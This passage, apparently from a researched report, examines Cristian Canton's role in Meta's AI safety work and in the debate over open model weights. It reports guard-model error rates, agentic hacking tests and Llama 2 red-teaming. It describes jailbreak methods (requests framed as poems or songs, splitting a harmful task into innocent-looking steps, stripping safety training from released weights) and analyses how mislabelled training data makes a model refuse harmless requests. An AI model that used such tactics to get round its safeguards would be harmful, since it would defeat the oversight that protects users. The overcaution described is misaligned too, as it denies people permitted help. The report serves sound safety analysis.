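The first two address the problem Willison raised. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Meta's results on a public test with ten agents. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% of the time with it. At the lower rate, an attacker who tried 40 unrelated attacks would still have about an even chance of getting one through. On a private dataset, AlignmentCheck missed 17% of attacks.

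The fourth version of CyberSecEval, also from April 2025, moved towards defence. It tests whether models can repair security flaws automatically and help the staff who monitor a company's network. Meta also offered selected partners a detector for AI-generated audio, to help them catch scams. The detector was close to Canton's older work on deepfakes. The announcement gives no error rates for it.

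### How often Llama Guard is wrong

Llama Guard 4 misses many harmful answers. According to Meta's figures, published by Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models, it catches 69% of harmful answers in English text (its recall) and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones. In the model card on chipmaker NVIDIA's site, its recall on other languages and on images ranges from 41% to 61%.

The first Llama Guard had a recall of 87% on answers in Meta's original test, but this doesn't mean the newer model is worse, because the newer test averages 13 categories equally and some are hard to judge from a conversation alone. Recognising defamation, for example, requires knowing whether a claim about a real person is true.

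As with deepfakes, false alarms matter most when harmful material is rare. If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers in English and 100 are harmful, then at Meta's rates Llama Guard 4 would catch 69 of the 100 and also flag 1,089 harmless answers, so about 94% of its flags would be mistakes.

Few outsiders have published error rates for Llama Guard 4. The software company Red Hat tested it on public datasets while checking a compressed copy. The original model caught 93% of the items in AdvBench Behaviors, 78% in AART and 71% in AdvBench Strings, so it misses a good deal, and how much depends heavily on the material. Red Hat's other scores imply that precision was 100% on all three datasets, which almost certainly means that they contain only harmful items. The tests therefore can't measure how often Llama Guard 4 flags harmless messages.

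### Attacks by agents

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledged two gaps in the 2023 attack test. They gave each model one request at a time, so they did not learn whether it could improve its code over several rounds. They also did not check whether its answers together would make a working attack. Both gaps matter more now that models work as agents.

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows the difference. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, though AISI had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

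The models received a goal and no further guidance. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

| | CyberSecEval attack test, 2023 | AISI's Zero Energy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 1,000 separate requests | One goal that takes many steps |
| What the model can do | Write an answer | Act, see the result and try again |
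| What counts | Whether the answer would help an attacker | Whether the attack succeeds |
| Refusals | Part of the score | Safeguards switched off |

CyberSecEval mostly measures whether a model is willing to help with an attack, while AISI measured whether a model could carry one out. A model that refused all 1,000 CyberSecEval requests might still be able to break into a network once someone removed its safeguards. AISI's result doesn't show how often the public versions of these models would help a criminal. The simulated network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Real companies may be harder to attack, although GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that the network was not simply easy.

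Meta had started to fill the gap before this. By August 2024, according to the review of malicious-code tests, CyberSecEval had added tests for prompt injection and autonomous attacks. But neither the 2023 test nor AISI's covers whether a model with its safeguards on would help with a long attack split into harmless-looking steps. Bhatt and colleagues had warned that a model might comply with requests split up this way.

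Safeguard models have a similar gap. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, says most of them check an agent's inputs and outputs, but not the steps in between. AlignmentCheck is one of the exceptions.

### Canton's part

Canton is not listed as an author of the Llama Guard paper, which has 11 authors, or the CyberSecEval paper, which has 21. In the Llama Guard paper, Inan and colleagues thank Canton and nine others for "helpful product, technical and organization support". They don't specify what each person did, and they don't include Canton in their separate list of the project's executive sponsors.

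Canton's link to CyberSecEval is weaker. Bhatt and colleagues thank everyone who helped from nine teams, including Responsible AI, where Canton had led engineering, but they do not name him.

An in-house red team labelled Llama Guard's training data, but Inan and colleagues don't identify the team. Although Canton had founded Meta's AI Red Team, Meta had more than one group that attacked its own systems, so crediting him with the labelling would be a guess.

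Other people seem to have led the later work. Canton is not an author of *LlamaFirewall* or of the 2025 paper on CyberSecEval's tests for network defenders. Joshua Saxe is the last author of both, and of the original CyberSecEval paper. In this field the last place often goes to the senior researcher, and Canton held it on the deepfake papers. The engineer Lauren Deason presented the new tools at Meta's LlamaCon event in April 2025 (Deason, 2025, *New Protection tools for Llama developers*).

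Meta's two launch announcements don't mention Canton either, but they name no individual employees, so his absence is weak evidence about who did the work. Managers also shape projects in ways that author lists don't show. On the available evidence, Canton gave some support to Llama Guard and had led engineering in a department that helped with CyberSecEval, but that evidence doesn't support calling him the creator or leader of Purple Llama.

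## What has Canton said about the safety of open models?

Canton has said little in his own words about whether companies should publish their models' weights. The fullest argument for doing so under his name is in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which has 68 authors. *Llama 2* argues that open release, "when done safely", would be a net benefit to society, and describes at length how Meta tried to release its models safely.

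### How Meta red-teamed Llama 2

More than 350 people took part, including Meta employees, contract workers and outside suppliers. Some were specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights, law or creative writing. Each joined a small team that focused on one kind of harm, such as human trafficking or unqualified medical advice, or on one way of asking, such as hypothetical questions, misspellings or long conversations. After each conversation the tester labelled the type of risk and rated it on a five-point scale. The testers tried prompts in several languages but judged only answers in English.

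Early versions of the model often refused a direct request but complied when the same request was phrased as a song or a poem, or in cheerful, positive language. Some versions supplied the material along with a statement that it was inappropriate. Meta used the conversations to train the next version, which the testers then attacked.

To track progress, Meta counted how many prompts per person per hour drew an answer that broke its rules. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, the rate fell over several rounds from 1.8 to 0.45, or from one failure about every 33 minutes to one about every 2 hours and 13 minutes. Even at the lower rate, 350 people working for eight hours would find about 1,260 such prompts. On average, each new version refused 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds.

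The hourly rate is the better evidence, because testers can change their approach when an old trick stops working, while the 90% refers to prompts that Meta already knew about. But the rate also depends on how skilled the testers are and what counts as a violation, so it can't be compared with another company's. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed red teaming across the AI industry and found no settled definition of it.

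Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it hadn't had enough time to red-team it. A month later it released a programming model of the same size, built on the same weights. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) lists Canton as an author and one of five red team leads. In three exercises, 25 Meta employees found that the model refused openly malicious requests but helped with code that had both harmless and harmful uses. Some of the security specialists among them doubted that this added much risk, since malicious code was already easy to find.

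*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists Canton as a core contributor, which means he worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project. Llama 3's red team found that long conversations and prompts that mixed languages led to more harmful answers. According to InfoconDB's *Taming the Beast*, Ivan Evtimov was the technical lead for red teaming Code Llama and Llama 3, so Canton's role was probably closer to management than daily testing.

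### Separate scores for helpfulness and safety

Red teaming finds bad answers, but Meta also needed a way to teach the model which answers were better. Annotators wrote prompts, compared two answers to each and chose one. Meta used more than a million of these choices to train reward models, which give an answer a score that later training tries to raise. A reward model learns by reducing this penalty:

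loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, and 1.31 if the scores are swapped.

Detailed instructions for a crime can be helpful and unsafe at once, so Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The safety score counted if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky, or if the score was below 0.15. Otherwise the helpfulness score counted. (Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted a penalty if the chatbot drifted too far from its earlier version.)

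The scores below are invented. "Christmas Crack" is a sweet, and the paper uses a request for its recipe as an example of a harmless prompt that looks dangerous.

| Prompt | Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam email, tagged as risky | Writes it | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Scam email, tagged as risky | Refuses | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Christmas Crack, not tagged | Gives the recipe | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
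| Christmas Crack, not tagged | Refuses | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Christmas Crack, tagged by mistake | Gives the recipe | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Christmas Crack, tagged by mistake | Refuses | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the last two rows, the refusal scores higher because helpfulness no longer counts. Mistakes like this would teach a chatbot to refuse harmless questions. Relying on the threshold alone would also have been risky, because it caught only 55% of unsafe answers in Meta's tests.

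### What Canton said from 2020 to 2023

Canton's earliest statement on openness, in his 2020 slides, was about deepfake detectors. He noted that keeping a detector closed works only as well as its owner can keep the secret, and can lead the owner to underestimate attackers. The next slide cites successful attacks on two open-source detectors, so he saw risks in both choices. Facebook kept its own detector closed that year. The slides don't show what he thought about open language models, which people can misuse directly as well as study for weaknesses.

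In August 2023, Meta and seven other companies let more than 2,000 people attack their chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Canton said in Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* that the data would help the companies understand "what are the failure modes" and which ones were surprising. This is an argument for outside testing, which doesn't require open weights, since the participants used the chatbots without downloading them.

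His best-known remark appeared in Forbes on 1 September. In *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI*, by Shrivastava (2023), Canton said that a model that refuses everything is "super safe but it's useless". The more useful a model becomes, he added, the more likely it is to stray into an unsafe answer. (The article dates his red team to 2019, which fits the history of the DFDC better than the 2020 date given by the supercomputing center.)

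Meta's own results largely support him. Touvron and colleagues increased the safety training data from nothing to about 100,000 examples, and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. False refusals rose, but only to about 0.05% of the requests in the helpfulness test. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the 0.05% figure "clearly very false". The disagreement may come from the choice of prompts, because people trying out a new chatbot often ask it about sensitive subjects. Touvron and colleagues admit that the safety training sometimes "goes too far".

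When Meta used a safeguard model, Llama Guard 3, to check both prompts and answers in English, violations by the largest Llama 3 model fell by 86%, but false refusals roughly doubled. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* makes Canton's point in nearly the same terms, describing a model that always refuses as "maximally safe, but not helpful in the slightest". *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) relays Meta's report that Llama 4 refused less often than its predecessor.

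Later that September, Canton gave a lecture on Llama 2 titled *Responsible AI in the age of GenAI*. Much of the wording on its slides comes from the paper, but he was blunter on one point: "Benchmarks do not tell the whole story!" A benchmark averages over many prompts, so a rare and serious failure barely changes the score. He said red teaming explores these "long tails".

The slides also give two reasons for Meta's decision to leave toxic text in the training data: a model must have seen hate speech to help detect it, and heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some groups of people. Meta therefore relied mostly on later safety training to reduce toxic output. On a standard test, 24.6% of the largest Llama 2 base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the chat version.

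Canton's only argument for open release in the lecture was that other companies would not have to repeat the 3.3 million hours of processor time used to train the Llama 2 models. Open release does save that time for anyone who would otherwise have trained a similar model, but many developers still trained their own. In July 2024, the Llama 3 paper listed 13 other families of open models.

### What he has said since leaving Meta

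Since 2025 Canton has talked more about technological independence. He told Ara that Europe's regulation would allow "responsible and inclusive AI", and that doing things properly matters more than winning a race. He also wanted European control over chip manufacturing and a "sovereign, Catalan, European AI" trained on data that reflects local values, but he did not mention open weights.

In January 2026, Canton told a conference that European science needed alternatives to American and Taiwanese chips. "Otherwise, we are doomed," he said, according to Science|Business' *Associate director at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center says alternatives needed*.

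Open weights could serve this goal, because a European laboratory that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the company that made it raises its prices or closes the service. But Canton did not make that argument in the Ara interview. A country can also become independent by training its own models and keeping them closed.

### The case for open weights

The strongest argument for open release is that it lets many more people find and fix problems. Researchers who have the weights can look inside the model, retrain it, and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. A company that offers a model only through its website can suddenly change the model or refuse access to a critic. Touvron and colleagues added that open models let small businesses build products they could not otherwise afford, and that they spread expertise beyond a few large companies.

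Outside scientists have tested Llama 2 with useful results. The Royal Society's *Science x AI red teaming workshop note* reports that the model's safeguards were mostly effective against familiar disinformation about COVID-19 and climate change. Participants also found that its answers often conveyed scientific uncertainty badly while sounding authoritative, a problem that non-experts could easily miss. However, testers at DEF CON made similar discoveries without open weights, finding about 2,700 flaws in nearly 17,000 conversations, according to Shrivastava.

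Supporters can also argue that a release does little harm if people could already get the same help elsewhere. Meta tested this with Llama 3 by giving 62 employees, half of them experienced attackers, two simulated hacking challenges of similar difficulty. They had internet access for both, and could also use the largest Llama 3 model for the second. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. Practice on the first challenge should have improved their results on the second, which makes the lack of a clear gain more convincing. But 62 people are too few to rule out a small benefit.

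In a separate study, pairs of participants spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some using only the internet and others using Llama 3 as well. Specialists graded the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups. Meta concluded that releasing the model carried a low risk of aiding such attacks.

### What a company gives up

The main objection is that anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training or run the model without a safeguard model. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, by the think tank CFG, says that this takes little effort and that thousands of such variants already circulate. Meta also cannot recall the weights once it has released them. Red teaming and Llama Guard 3 therefore improve safety only when users leave the protections in place.

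One reply is that people also get past the safeguards on closed models, as they did at DEF CON. But the owner of a closed model can repair it for everyone at once and block a user who keeps attacking it. Another reply is that other developers would publish weights even if Meta stopped. CFG describes the open-weight field as dominated by Chinese models, so restraint by one American company would have a limited effect. Any single release therefore matters less, though the released model is no safer.

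The argument from existing alternatives was good for Llama 3 but is weaker now. In Meta's tests, Llama 3 failed every time it tried to exploit a vulnerable computer without human help. In 2026, two closed OpenAI models broke into AISI's simulated company network in every completed run. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published that October by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how long the best downloadable models take to catch up. If the gap stays the same, downloadable models will have similar skills around the middle of 2027.

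The delay gives defenders about half a year to find and fix weaknesses first, using the stronger closed models. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly organisations install the fixes.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers decide how openly to release each model after rigorously assessing its risks. It found that developers' safety practices differ greatly and that there is no widely accepted standard for making that decision. The proposal seems sensible, because the evidence that supported releasing Llama 3 doesn't apply to a much more capable model. Its weakness is that developers have to get the tests right before release, when nobody yet knows what people will do with the model.

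### Meta's position and Canton's

After making its conditional case for open release in 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 3 and, in April 2025, Llama 4. Those releases don't show whether Meta still publishes the weights of its best models at the end of 2026.

Canton put his name to the 2023 position and repeated part of it in a lecture, but he did both as a Meta employee, and in his slides he credited the cost savings to "Meta's open source strategy". Views from his new workplace shouldn't be attributed to him either. Diego Perino, director of the supercomputing center's AI Institute, said in Yicai's *Europe Is on Different AI Path Than US, China* that Europe was building an open and transparent ecosystem of models. In the statements quoted here, Canton doesn't say whether some models are too dangerous to release openly, or how a company should respond when people remove the safeguards.
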